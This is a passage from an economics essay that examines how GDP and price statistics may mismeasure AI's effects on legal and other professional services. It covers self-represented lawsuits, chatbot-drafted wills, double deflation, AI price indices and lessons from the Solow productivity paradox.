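Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints by these self-represented plaintiffs. Complaints with such signs cited far more legal sources than the others, so a measure based on citations would rate them as better work. But courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. The plaintiffs who filed them won no more often than the others and were more likely to be filing for the first time. AI may therefore have brought weaker cases to court without making any particular complaint worse.

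Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found AI-generated text in 1 percent of sampled complaints in 2023 and 18 percent in early 2026. They also counted docket entries, the motions, responses, orders and hearings that a court records in each case. By mid-2025, self-represented cases generated 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI, partly because there were more cases. The cases didn't finish any sooner, and their outcomes suggested little change in the quality of the cases.

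The national accounts estimate government output mainly from staff pay, so measured output doesn't change if the same judges deal with more than twice as many entries. When a company pays lawyers to respond to a hopeless complaint, the fees count as legal industry output, even though the company would rather not have needed the service.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests, from the same figures, that AI may be helping people bring these lawsuits without a lawyer, and possibly win. But Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that self-represented litigants still very rarely won, so it was unclear whether they had better access to justice in any substantive sense.

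### Work that nobody used to buy

When analysis becomes cheap enough, people order it for purposes that never justified the old price. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a literature review that falls from $2,000 to $2. A company that used to commission one for an important project can now have one before every project, or even before a job interview, but the accounts record only the $2 of computing for each one.

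The old price overstates what the extra reviews are worth. A company that wouldn't pay $2,000 for a review must have valued it at less than that, and one that orders it now must value it at more than $2. If the typical extra review is worth $20, then 1,000 of them are worth $20,000. At the $2,000 a person would have charged for each, they would be valued at $2 million.

If the work helps a business, much of its value can reach GDP later. Pasternak (2026), in *New Research*, quotes the chief legal officer of Everlaw, who says AI lets in-house lawyers do things they couldn't do before, such as finding company inventions that could be patented. If one of those patents leads to more sales or licence fees, the national accounts will include them. If none does, the accounts are right to record only the cost of the search. But GDP won't show that AI was responsible, and it will miss the gain if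 statisticians mismeasure the company's output.

There is little evidence on how much of this new work is being done. SemiAnalysis cites anecdotes that a large share of AI use goes to work nobody previously paid for. It also notes that computing and mathematics account for 37 percent of the text processed by Anthropic's models, while software investment's contribution to GDP has stayed on its pre-AI trend. This pattern could mean that programmers are producing a lot of valuable software that the national accounts miss, or that they are running many failed attempts or building tools of little value.

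Growth in AI output doesn't show how much more valuable professional work has become, either. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing rose from about $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025, and that quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. Their adjustment rests on the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which fell by about 94 percent a year, but a memo that costs a sixteenth as much to write isn't 16 times as useful as a result. They acknowledge that better scores may not translate into economic value.

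### A will without a lawyer

SemiAnalysis uses the example of a simple will to show how work can disappear from the national accounts. The price of a basic will fell from $400 to $150 over 30 years, and AI can now draft one for about 50 cents. When a family pays a lawyer $150, the fee counts as household consumption and adds $150 to GDP. If the family uses a chatbot instead, the legal industry loses $150 of receipts and a software company gains 50 cents. If the chatbot is free, the accounts may show no household spending on the will. Coyle and Poquiz report that in 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and 400 million weekly users, so about 4 percent of users paid for that service.

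But if the family spends the other $149.50 on restaurant meals, and restaurants can supply them, total spending returns to its old level. The accounts then show $150 less legal work, 50 cents more software and $149.50 more restaurant food. Real GDP is about the same as before, even though the family is better off because it now has both the will and the meals.

A price index could capture this gain if statisticians treated the chatbot's will as the same product as the lawyer's. They would then record a price fall of more than 99 percent and no drop in the volume of wills. But the producer price index for legal services covers what law firms charge, and the 50-cent will comes from a software company, so the index never compares the two prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Commodity* (2026) shows legal services at 205.8 in October 2026, up from 100 in March 2009,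 with no large fall in recent months. One would expect this whether or not families were switching to chatbots.

The two wills may not be equivalent, though. A lawyer might ask about a child from an earlier marriage whom the family hadn't thought to mention, and make sure the right people witness the signing. Mistakes in a will usually come to light after the person who wrote it has died. Treating the two wills as identical would overstate the gain, and adjusting for the difference would again require data on outcomes.

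Even if the wills were equivalent, it isn't obvious that GDP should include the gain. If a website sells finished wills for $20, the family has switched from one market product to a cheaper one, and leaving out the price fall is an ordinary measurement error. A similar error occurred with mobile phones. Korinek and McKelvey cite a 1999 study by the economist Jerry Hausman, which found that American consumer price statistics overstated telecommunications inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because they were slow to include mobile service.

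When the family drafts the will with a general-purpose chatbot, it does much of the work itself, including deciding what to ask, supplying the facts and checking the result. The national accounts leave out most unpaid services that households produce for themselves, such as cooking and childcare. SemiAnalysis describes a broader test that the economist Margaret Reid proposed in 1934, which counts work as productive if the household could have paid someone else to do it. Drafting the will passes that test, but so does washing the dishes, so counting only the will would be inconsistent. Adopting the test would change GDP far more than AI has, since the UK's Office for National Statistics has valued household production at 63.1 percent of GDP.

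### Gains that bypass GDP

*Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet* (Hulten and Nakamura, 2017) offers a way to think about such gains. Standard growth accounting measures resource-saving technical change, in which producers make the same output with less labour and capital. The paper adds output-saving technical change, in which consumers get more benefit from the same output.

They build on work by Kelvin Lancaster, who argued in the 1960s that people value the characteristics of what they buy. A dinner party provides company as well as calories. In Hulten and Nakamura's notation, Q is the output people buy and g is the "consumption technology" that turns it into the characteristics they want:

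utility = U(g(Q))

A better production process increases the Q that an economy can make from given resources. Better information improves g, so utility rises even if Q stays the same. Their examples are mostly about the internet, such as product reviews that help a shopper choose a better item for the same money. GDP measures Q, so it leaves these gains out. In their column for VoxEU, they write the growth of consumer welfare as a sum:

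welfare growth = output-saving change + resource-saving change + growth in labour and capital

Hulten and Nakamura propose an "expanded GDP", which adds to ordinary GDP what consumers would be willing to pay for output-saving gains, meaning those that let people get the same benefit from less purchased output. Suppose a family would have paid $150 for a lawyer's will but values a chatbot's version at $60 less because it might contain a mistake. If the chatbot's will costs 50 cents, the family gains $89.50. Another family that would never have hired a lawyer, and values the chatbot's will at $40, gains $39.50. Both estimates depend on what people say or reveal about their preferences. Hulten and Nakamura note that much of the information on the internet has a direct price of zero, and therefore no monetary yardstick.

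Estimates for earlier digital services suggest that the missing value can be large without changing growth much. The VoxEU column puts the value of selected internet applications between $100 billion and $1 trillion, or 0.6 to 5.6 percent of US GDP, which was around $18 trillion at the time. If the value built up evenly over 20 years, it added between 0.03 and 0.28 percentage points a year to welfare growth. Hulten and Nakamura leave open whether this was enough to offset the slowdown in GDP growth.

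Their classification is open to dispute. *Discussant Comments*, a set of slides responding to their paper, asks how internet technology differs from washing machines and refrigerators, which also changed what households could do for themselves. The slides suggest that the change might count as resource-saving after all under economist Gary Becker's approach, in which households combine their own time with things they buy. Writing a will with a chatbot fits that description, because the family uses some of its own time and a little software to produce what it used to buy. The gain still falls outside GDP, but measuring it would require data on how long families spend on such tasks.

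Coyle and Poquiz apply the term more widely, to cases where AI speeds up legal services and recorded output falls. The older term is more accurate for a law firm that finishes a contract review in half the time. The firm produces the same output with fewer resources, and GDP is supposed to include that output. If the figures show less legal work, the price index is wrong.

### The dark output argument

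In its May 2026 essay, SemiAnalysis calls all these cases "dark output", meaning economic value from AI that official statistics leave out or badly distort. Dark output includes both work that AI does in place of people and new work that nobody used to buy. SemiAnalysis expects the new work to become the larger part in the long run. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports a similar view from the Nobel laureate economist Michael Spence, who says the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics.

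The essay's best-known number, $1.5 trillion, is the labour cost of tasks that current AI could plausibly take over or speed up, not an estimate of missing GDP. SemiAnalysis ranks the evidence for each task and includes those where businesses say they already use AI in production. It has found no cases with stronger support, such as a firm successfully defending AI's work in court or an insurer covering the risk. Most of the evidence it has collected shows AI helping workers rather than replacing them. Even where AI does replace them, output disappears from the figures only if the price falls without the price index recording it or if the work moves out of the market. The essay makes much the same exception.

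The claim that service accounts don't allow for productivity gains is too strong. It holds where the price index tracks realised hourly rates, but not where the index tracks the price of finished work, as American rules allow for consulting firms and flat legal fees.

The will is an awkward example for the essay because it is one of the few legal services that BLS prices as a finished product. If the lawyers in its sample cut their price for a standard will from $400 to $150, the producer price index should show the drop. BLS would miss the further drop to 50 cents because that price comes from a different seller.

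SemiAnalysis also argues that legal prices may appear to rise when AI takes over the simplest documents and leaves lawyers with the expensive ones. A simple average of all fees would rise in that case, but an index that follows the same service at the same firm wouldn't rise just because another service had disappeared. The essay notes that the consumer price index for legal services has risen 4.6-fold since 1987, or about 4 percent a year, and concludes that it is effectively an index of employment costs. The rise alone doesn't show that. BLS links the slower growth of legal producer prices after 2008 partly to changes in how firms set their fees, which an index of pay alone wouldn't reflect.

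The essay also miscounts the effect of business purchases on GDP. In one of its examples, a company stops paying an outside provider $10,000 for a human resources service and does the work itself with $10 of AI, and GDP falls by $9,990. The provider and its suppliers lose $10,000 of value added. But the company's costs fall by $9,990, so if it sells the same products at the same prices, its own value added rises by that amount. The AI company gains the remaining $10, so GDP doesn't change. The essay's figure would be right for a household, because a household's savings on a service don't count as income or output.

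The table separates the cases that SemiAnalysis groups together.

| What changes | What the accounts record | Is it an error? |
|---|---|---|
| A law firm's reviews catch more mistakes for the same fee | No extra output | Yes, because better quality should count as more output |
| A firm that bills by the hour needs half the time, and the index follows its rate | Half as much output | Yes, the index misses a fall in price |
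| A family buys a finished will from a website instead of a lawyer | A small purchase replaces a large one | Yes, to the extent that the two wills are equivalent |
| A family drafts its own will with a chatbot | The fee disappears and the family's time doesn't count | Mostly no, because GDP excludes this kind of household work |
| A company's own staff take over its contract reviews | Legal output falls and the company's value added rises | Not in GDP, though the credit moves to another industry |
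| A manager gets a cheap AI briefing that nobody would have bought before | The cost of the computing and any later effect on the company's sales or costs | Usually no |

### How much work has moved

Companies say they are sending less work to law firms. Pasternak reports that in a survey of 300 American in-house legal professionals, released in October 2026 by Everlaw and Wakefield Research, 54 percent had already reduced the volume of work they sent out because of AI, and another 44 percent intended to start within a year. According to Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), the share of in-house teams using generative AI for legal work rose from 23 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2025 and 86 percent in 2026. The share is similar in Britain and Europe, where Wheway (2026), in *‘We now ask the AI first’*, reports that 82 percent of more than 250 senior in-house lawyers were already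 introducing it in their teams, and that AI is often the first place they turn.

The companies behind these surveys have commercial interests in the results. Everlaw sells legal software, and Thomson Reuters, which worked on the European survey, sells legal AI products. The Lawyers Weekly article *9 in 10 in-house legal teams move or consider moving work* (Taylor, 2026) covers a report by Axiom, which supplies lawyers to in-house teams and would benefit if those teams left traditional firms. The report's headline figure also combines teams that have moved work with teams that are only considering it. An earlier Axiom report, covered in *Only 7% of legal teams have cracked the AI code, survey finds* (Robbie, 2026), found that fewer than one in ten teams turn AI into meaningful business value, which suggests that many have gained little from it so far.

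Law firms' accounts show no sign that clients are taking away large amounts of work. Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to record increases in billing rates, strong demand and higher productivity, which in this industry usually means more hours per lawyer. Clients aren't obviously spending less either. Law360's *AI Costs Outpace Budget Gains For In-House Legal Teams* reports that heads of legal departments expect bigger budgets next year, but not big enough to relieve the pressure from AI projects, salaries and outside lawyers' fees.

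Both sets of evidence could be right if little work has moved. The survey figures don't show how much each team cut. If the 54 percent each cut their outside work by 5 percent, and they buy about as much as other companies, law firms would have lost 2.7 percent of their corporate work. That is about equal to the growth in demand that law firms recorded in early 2026, so they could have lost that much and still been busier than before.

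The same caution applies to clients' savings. In Everlaw's 2026 survey, only 8 percent of respondents reported no savings from their outside firms' use of AI, but 56 percent called their savings moderate and only 13 percent called them significant. In Everlaw's 2025 research, nearly three-fifths didn't know whether their law firms were using AI, so some clients may only now be noticing savings that began earlier. Clients could also be getting discounts on particular jobs while paying more overall, since rates have risen so quickly.

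For households, the clearest evidence is the rise in lawsuits filed without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson analysed about 2.8 million federal civil filings and found that the share with a self-represented plaintiff rose from 11.3 percent before ChatGPT's release to 16.9 percent afterwards. The increase was largest in civil rights cases and a group of other cases under federal statutes, and close to zero in intellectual property, where plaintiffs need sustained expert help. Shah and Levy separately found almost the same overall rise. Neither paper proves that AI caused the increase, because everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, leaving no comparison group.

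Lawyers probably wouldn't have handled most of these cases. In Cohen-Sasson's data, self-represented plaintiffs filed about 2,270 more cases a quarter on average after ChatGPT's release, while plaintiffs with lawyers filed about 1,020 fewer. Even if all of those 1,020 cases had become self-represented ones, they would explain less than half of the increase. The true share is probably smaller, because part of the decline in cases with lawyers began before ChatGPT. The rest of the new cases might otherwise never have reached court. These plaintiffs' use of chatbots didn't reduce the legal fees counted in GDP, because they weren't paying a lawyer before.

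Google clicks to law firm websites from people searching for a type of legal help fell 36 percent in the summer of 2026, according to a marketing company's figure reported in Legal Futures' *Practice-area searches to law firms fell 36% this summer* (2026), while clicks from people searching for a firm by name held steady. People may be asking chatbots instead, or reading an AI summary on the search page and then calling a lawyer. So far, small law firms don't seem to be shrinking. Legal Futures' *Small law firms are growing with more confidence* (2026) reports that 62 percent had grown over the past three to four years, up from 58 percent in the previous survey, and only 4 percent had declined.

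Tax advice and consulting have no comparable survey evidence. In Choi and Xie's study, accountants who used AI supported more clients than those who did not, although preparing a routine tax return is an obvious task for a chatbot. A company that uses AI to write its own market analysis may not have hired a consultant for it before, in which case consultants lose no fees.

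## How an error in one industry reaches GDP

An hourly-rate price index makes the legal industry's measured output too small, but the error reaches GDP only when the work goes to a final user, meaning a household, a government, a foreign customer or a business making an investment. When a company buys the work as an input, the error just shifts measured value added from the legal industry to the company's own industry.

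### A law firm and a manufacturer

Suppose a manufacturer sells $1,000 of goods to households and buys $100 of legal work from a law firm that buys nothing from other businesses. The law firm's value added is $100, the manufacturer's is $900, and GDP is $1,000. AI then lets the lawyers do the same work in half the time, and they cut their fee to $50. The manufacturer sells the same goods at the same price. The price of legal work has halved, but the price index follows the hourly rate and shows no change.

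| In the prices of the first year | Before AI | After AI, correct index | After AI, index shows no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm's real output | $100 | $100 | $50 |
| Manufacturer's real sales | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Manufacturer's real legal purchases | $100 | $100 | $50 |
| Manufacturer's real value added | $900 | $900 | $950 |
| GDP | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With the faulty index, the law firm's real output halves along with its hours, so its measured productivity doesn't change. The manufacturer appears to make the same goods with half as much legal help. Its real value added rises 5.6 percent, although its own staff work the same hours in the same way. The lawyers' gain therefore appears in the official figures as the manufacturer's productivity growth.

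The result is the same if the law firm keeps its fee at $100. An index of realised hourly rates then doubles, so the accounts again show $50 of legal work for both seller and buyer.

Now suppose the law firm sells its $100 of work to households instead. The fee falls to $50 but the price index doesn't change, so measured real household spending on legal services falls from $100 to $50, although families receive as much legal work as before. No client's value added rises to offset this, so measured real GDP also falls by $50. The error remains even if families spend the savings elsewhere. If they buy $50 of restaurant meals that the economy would not otherwise have produced, true real GDP rises to $150 and measured real GDP stays at $100.

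### Double deflation

The two errors cancel in the manufacturer's case because statisticians use the same price index for the legal work twice, once as the law firm's output and once as the manufacturer's input. This method is called double deflation:

real value added = (sales / output price index) − (purchased inputs / input price index)

The manufacturer's real value added is 1,000 / 1 − 50 / 1 = $950 with the faulty index and 1,000 / 1 − 50 / 0.5 = $900 with the correct one. The published accounts link changes from one year to the next, so their arithmetic is more complicated, but the principle is the same.

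Some estimates use single deflation, which divides an industry's value added by the price index for its output and ignores the prices of its inputs. *Improved Annual Industry Accounts for 1998–2003* (Moyer, Planting and colleagues, 2004) explains that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) used single deflation for its early estimates for 2003 because it didn't yet have detailed data for that year. Single deflation gives about the same answer as double deflation if input and output prices rise at about the same rate, which they wouldn't do if the price of professional work fell suddenly.

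In the example, single deflation gives the manufacturer $950 of real value added whichever legal price index the office uses. With the faulty index, the law firm's real value added is $50 and the total is $1,000, which is correct. Correcting the index raises the law firm's figure to $100 and the total to $1,050, which is $50 too high. An office that calculated GDP by adding up singly deflated industries would therefore make its total less accurate by fixing its legal price index.

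BEA avoids this problem in its headline figure because it calculates GDP by adding up final spending. Household consumption, for example, was $18.8 trillion of the $27.7 trillion total for 2023, according to BEA (2024). Companies' ordinary legal bills are not counted as final spending, so the price index for corporate legal work does not directly affect the headline figure.

Any mismatch between GDP growth and the industry figures appears separately as growth "not allocated by industry". Before BEA combined its two sets of industry accounts in 2004, its industry figures added up to 4.7 percent growth for 1999, while GDP grew 4.5 percent. Moyer and colleagues report that the combined accounts removed the 1999 gap and narrowed the average gap by 0.2 percentage points.

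Double deflation requires data on what each industry bought, and those data are incomplete. In the benchmark for 2012, according to BEA's *The 2021 Annual Update of the Industry Economic Accounts* (2021), manufacturers and mining companies reported legal and accounting costs separately, while retailers, wholesalers and many service businesses reported a single figure for all professional and technical services. BEA then adjusted its estimates until total purchases of each service matched the amount supplied. The lawyers' unmeasured gain is still credited to their clients as a group, but part of a bank's share might be credited to a retailer.

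### Purchases that no other error offsets

Households buy wills, divorces and tax returns for their own use. The unmeasured gain per dollar spent may be smaller for these services than for corporate work, because many of them are priced by the finished job, and BEA deflates legal output partly with price indices from its consumer spending accounts.

When a city hires a law firm, the fee counts as government spending. The accounts estimate government output from costs, so a price index that overstates legal prices understates the city's real purchases and therefore its output. The same happens with many charities. By contrast, the accounts measure a manufacturer's output from the goods it sells, independently of its legal bill.

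When an American engineering firm designs a bridge for a Canadian client, its fee counts as a US export. If the price index doesn't reflect a gain in the firm's productivity, measured real exports and real US GDP are too low. The client's cost is recorded in Canada's accounts, so the missed gain doesn't appear in the figures for any other American industry.

**Investment.** When businesses buy software or research, the purchase counts as investment. BEA deflates the output of computer systems designers with its own software price indices. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) describes these indices as a mixture of input costs and comparisons of the same product's price over time. To the extent that the indices follow input costs, programmers who write twice as much working software in an hour add nothing extra to measured investment.

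An error in measuring investment also affects later years. If a company installs software that is worth $150 at the old prices but the accounts record it as $100, its measured capital stock is $50 too small. When the software later helps the company produce more, part of its contribution shows up as total factor productivity, because the accounts omit that $50 of capital.

The line between investment and ordinary purchases is partly a convention. Bontadini and colleagues argue that redesigning how a company works creates a lasting asset, and they count management consulting as part of that investment. National accounts treat much of this spending as a current cost. Under the present rules, an error in the price of a reorganisation project for a manufacturer mostly cancels out of GDP. If accountants reclassified the project as investment, the error would reach GDP in full.

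### Who buys professional services

The best data on who buys professional services are for law. Individuals paid 47.5 percent of law firms' receipts in 1997. In the 2012 economic census, they paid 24.3 percent and businesses paid 70.6 percent, so the share of legal output in which a price error reaches GDP shrank considerably.

The household share has since grown again. In the second quarter of 2025, law firms subject to federal income tax received $32.8 billion from households, $67.8 billion from businesses and $5.5 billion from governments, according to a quarterly Census Bureau survey published by FRED (*Revenue from Households for 5411*, *Revenue from Businesses for 5411* and *Revenue from Governments for 5411*). Households therefore accounted for 30.9 percent of the total, businesses for 63.9 percent and governments for 5.2 percent. The household share, calculated the same way, was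 25.6 percent in the second quarter of 2012.

Household and government fees together made up about 36 percent of the total in 2025. The true final-use share is probably somewhat higher, because the survey doesn't list foreign clients separately and some business fees count as investment. The share may also have changed since, as business payments in the last quarter of 2025 were 14 percent higher than a year earlier and the survey has no household figure for that quarter.

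For other professions, the evidence comes from input-output tables, which show how much each industry sells to every other industry and to final users. BLS's *PPI Updates Commodity Weight Allocations for the Final Demand–Intermediate Demand Aggregation Structure* (2026) uses BEA's 2017 tables to sort industries into four stages, based on how much they sell to final users and to industries close to final users. The notice doesn't publish the underlying percentages, but its sorting rules limit what they can be.

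| Industry | Stage | Share sold to final users, under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Legal services | 1 | Less than 60% |
| Accounting, tax preparation and payroll | 1 | Less than 60% |
| Management consulting | 1 | Less than 60% |
| Architecture and engineering | 2 | Less than 70% |
| Computer systems design | 2 | Less than 70% |
| Custom computer programming | 3 | Less than 75% |
| Scientific research and development | 4 | 75% or more |

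These limits are approximate, because BLS moved some industries to a different stage after applying the rules.

The weights in the notice allow a closer estimate for general management consulting, with final users buying roughly 30 to 40 percent of it. Consulting has a weight of 0.318 in the final-demand price index and 1.564 in the index of services that businesses buy as inputs. These weights aren't directly comparable because the two indices cover different amounts of spending. But the 2026 update moved part of several services' sales from one index to the other, and the sizes of those changes imply that the final-demand index covers two to three and a half times as much spending.

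BLS did not replace the 2012 tables with the 2017 tables until January 2026. Its current data on who buys professional services therefore predate generative AI, and the mix of buyers can shift by several percentage points in a decade, as the household share of legal fees has.

### How much GDP growth could be missing

These shares allow a rough estimate of the missing growth:

missing GDP growth = sector's share of GDP × share sold to final users × hidden gain per year

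In FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series for sector 54, professional, scientific and technical services had value added of $2,221 billion in 2023, which was 8.0 percent of GDP. The sector includes computer services, research and some unrelated businesses such as veterinary practices, so this figure overstates the size of the professions discussed here.

Forty percent is a reasonable middle figure for the share sold to final users, slightly above the 36 percent for law to allow for exports and for the higher shares in research and programming. The low case uses 30 percent and the high case 60 percent.

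The middle case for the hidden gain is 20 percent over five years, or 3.7 percent a year. The low case is 5 percent, which is closer to the savings that surveys of whole workplaces have found so far. The high case is 40 percent, which would require AI to take over a large part of professional work. These figures cover only the part of the gain that the price indices miss, so the total gain would be larger.

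| Share sold to final users | Hidden gain of 5% over five years | Hidden gain of 20% | Hidden gain of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The figures are percentage points of annual GDP growth. In the middle case, reported GDP growth is 0.12 points a year too low. That is about a twentieth of US growth in 2019, the last year before the pandemic, when GDP grew 2.3 percent, and it would be hard to see among ordinary revisions. By the fifth year, GDP would be missing roughly $200 billion of annual output, based on the sector's 2025 value added of $2,494 billion.

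The sector's own measured growth would be 3.7 points a year too low, about 30 times the error in GDP. The other 60 percent of the gain, worth 0.18 points of GDP growth a year, would appear in the figures for the sector's business clients, so other industries would seem to grow about 0.2 points a year faster than they did. A researcher looking for AI's effects could then find them in manufacturing or banking and conclude that lawyers and consultants had gained nothing.

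The table's estimates could be too low because they are based on value added. Value added is the right base if AI makes the professionals' own work more productive but doesn't save on rent, databases or outside specialists. If the gain applied to the whole fee, the calculation should use total sales. The firm that earned $10 million in fees had value added of $7 million, so its sales were 1.43 times its value added. At that ratio, the middle estimate would rise from 0.12 to 0.17 points.

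The estimate could also be too high, because it assumes that the hidden gain is as large in work for final users as in work for businesses. In law, the gain is probably smaller in work for households. Software and research, by contrast, mostly go to final users, and their deflators depend heavily on input costs, so errors in measuring them probably matter more for GDP than errors in measuring legal fees.

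### AI subscriptions and their prices

Spending on AI tools creates another measurement problem. Bontadini and colleagues explain that when a law firm pays for an AI model by subscription or per use, the national accounts treat the payment as an ordinary purchased input. The 2025 revision of the international standards for these accounts counts software licences of a year or more as assets, but not pay-per-use access or standard subscriptions to AI models.

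If the AI supplier is in the same country, an error in the price of AI cancels out in GDP, just as an error in legal prices does. Suppose AI gets cheaper for a given quality and the price index misses it. The AI company's measured real output is then too low. The law firm appears to have used less AI than it did, so its measured real value added is too high by the same amount.

If the law firm imports the AI, no domestic supplier's output offsets the error, and measured GDP is too high. Suppose a British firm pays an American company £100,000 a year for AI, and the price of AI of a given quality falls 38.5 percent. The next year, £100,000 buys as much AI as £163,000 bought the year before. If the British statistics office records no price change, it understates real imports by £63,000 and overstates the law firm's real value added and British GDP by the same amount. This partly cancels the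 effect of an hourly-rate index, which makes measured GDP too low.

The 38.5 percent comes from Bontadini and colleagues, who tracked the prices of leading AI models from March 2023 to March 2026. The price of processing a given amount of text fell about 24.5 percent a year. After adjusting for the models' scores on a broad index of benchmarks, the decline was 38.5 percent a year. Their regression uses only 19 model releases, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the adjusted rate runs from 14 to 56 percent.

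The adjustment divides the price by the benchmark index, on which one 2024 model scores about 130 and a 2025 model scores 150. If the index's zero were set 100 points higher, the same models would score about 30 and 50, and the adjusted price would fall much faster. The result therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of zero. The usual quality adjustment puts a value on each measurable feature of a product. This suits AI poorly because improvements often come in jumps that no stable list of features captures.

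Other methods produce very different results. Korinek and McKelvey, in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, find that better algorithms have contributed more to the growth of quality-adjusted AI output than either new data centres or better chips, so an index of hardware prices would miss the largest source of that growth. They estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 94 percent a year. At that rate, the British firm's £100,000 would count as £1.7 million of AI at the old price. For a firm with £1 million of real output, double deflation would then give negative real value added, even though its lawyers were doing more than before.

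That absurd result reflects the difference between what AI can do and what it is worth to the buyer. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (2026) points out that extra speed and power may matter less to users beyond some point. A law firm that already gets good contract summaries gains little when the model improves at advanced mathematics.

Statisticians also struggle to establish which country AI comes from. Coyle and Poquiz list cross-border purchases of AI among the main gaps in current data. The computing for a single request may take place in any of several countries. Bontadini and colleagues report that recent international guidance recommends recording transactions by who pays whom, because statistical offices can't reliably locate the computing.

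Bontadini and colleagues estimate that worldwide revenue from AI software and services was only about $72 billion in 2025, less than 3 percent of the value added of American professional services alone. They project about $1.9 trillion for 2035. At that scale, a price index that missed most of AI's price decline could distort measured GDP in countries that import most of their AI.

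## What the earlier productivity paradox showed about mismeasurement

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American labour productivity had grown 2.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and only 1.1 percent a year afterwards, while companies filled their offices with computers. Economists spent the next decade arguing over this "Solow paradox", and they now make many of the same arguments about AI.

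Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed seven explanations for the paradox. The simplest was that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter. An input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of costs multiplied by its own growth rate, so an input that makes up 1 percent of costs and grows 20 percent a year adds only 0.2 percentage points. Computers made up about 2 percent or less of the capital stock, and the estimates Triplett reviewed put their contribution at around 0.2 points a year. The estimate rose to 0.3 or 0.4 points if computers were assumed to earn unusually high returns.

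Other economists thought that the benefits of computers would come later, or that companies were wasting much of the money they spent on them. The most relevant explanation here is that computers had gone mainly to industries whose output statisticians couldn't measure.

### Where the computers went

In his 1994 presidential address to the American Economic Association, reprinted as Griliches (1998), *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, Zvi Griliches imagined a scale of measurability with wheat at one end and lawyers' services at the other. He classed farming, mining, manufacturing, transport and utilities as "reasonably measurable", but not construction, trade, finance, government and other services.

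The measurable industries produced 48.7 percent of American output in 1947 and 30.9 percent in 1990. Over three-quarters of computer investment went to the rest of the economy, including households and government. Griliches concluded that the gains from computers were probably real but largely invisible in the data.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Board approached the same problem through profits. They split business output by legal form, using data through mid-1996, and found that output per hour in partnerships and sole proprietorships grew 4.8 percent a year from 1960 to 1973, then fell 1.9 percent a year to 1980 and 0.5 percent a year after that. Yet the owners' share of the income held up. In the accounts, this was possible only if these businesses raised their prices much faster than corporations did, by 6.7 percent a year against 4 percent.

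A large group of businesses is unlikely to become less efficient for two decades and stay as profitable as before. More likely, the price indices overstated inflation. When the Federal Reserve economists assumed instead that productivity had been flat in every service industry where it had measured as falling, aggregate productivity growth came out nearly half a percentage point a year higher. They considered even that assumption pessimistic, since it allowed those industries no improvement.

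### The record of legal services

Law was the worst case among the services they examined. Its measured output per hour fell 2.77 percent a year from 1977 to 1994. If that figure is right, an hour of a lawyer's time produced 38 percent less in 1994 than in 1977, even though law offices had acquired word processors and computerised research in the meantime.

Gordon (1995), in *Problems in the Measurement and Performance of Service-Sector Productivity*, gives a longer record, in output per person instead of per hour.

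| Period | Legal services, growth in output per person, % a year | All private industries |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–72 | 1.14 | 2.21 |
| 1972–79 | −3.75 | 0.07 |
| 1979–87 | −3.72 | 1.04 |
| 1987–92 | 0.55 | 0.94 |

Measured productivity fell nearly 4 percent a year from 1972 to 1987. The hourly-rate problem alone can't explain this slump, since it would normally leave measured productivity flat. The deflator must also have risen about 4 percent a year faster than the industry's income per person. US national accountants once deflated all legal work with the prices that households paid, which might explain some of the gap. A growing share of junior lawyers, who bring in lower fees, would also have lowered measured productivity.

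The record since 1987 is hardly more trustworthy. Gordon finds that legal productivity rose slightly from 1987 to 1992, while the Federal Reserve's breakdown shows output per hour falling 3.61 percent a year from 1990 to 1994. The two calculations cover different periods and use different measures, but both draw on the national accounts, and they disagree even on whether productivity rose or fell.

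Both also predate the producer price index for law offices, which began in December 1996. That index improved the source data, but producer prices for legal services have still risen about 4.2 percent a year since March 2009, close to the long-run rise in the consumer index for legal fees. A law firm's receipts per hour therefore have to grow more than 4 percent a year for the official method to show any productivity growth.

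### What better service data revealed

In some industries, researchers could check the official figures against a physical measure of output. *The Productivity Slowdown, Measurement Issues, and the Explosion of Computer Power* (Baily and Gordon, 1988) did this for airlines. The deflator in the national accounts implied that fares almost tripled between 1972 and 1986, but revenue per passenger-mile rose only about 60 percent. The official index had ignored discount fares. Output per airline employee had appeared to fall 0.2 percent a year, when it had actually risen 3.6 to 3.9 percent a year. A legal price index that followed standard rates and missed client discounts would make the same error.

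Evidence that an industry is badly measured doesn't establish that its productivity is growing faster than the figures show, because better data can also lower the estimate. In the national accounts, for example, bank output was assumed to grow as fast as bank inputs, so productivity growth was zero by definition. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted deposits, loans and trust accounts instead, and found productivity growth of 2 percent a year. But Triplett points to research using what he considers more sensible measures of bank output, in which banks' total factor productivity fell while the BLS series was rising sharply.

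Gordon reviewed the evidence again in 1995 and concluded that he and Baily had understated the measurement errors. He thought a full set of corrections could easily double the recorded productivity growth of American business outside farming and manufacturing, which had been only 0.8 percent a year since 1987. Even so, he did not think the errors explained the slowdown.

### Why a constant error cannot explain a slowdown

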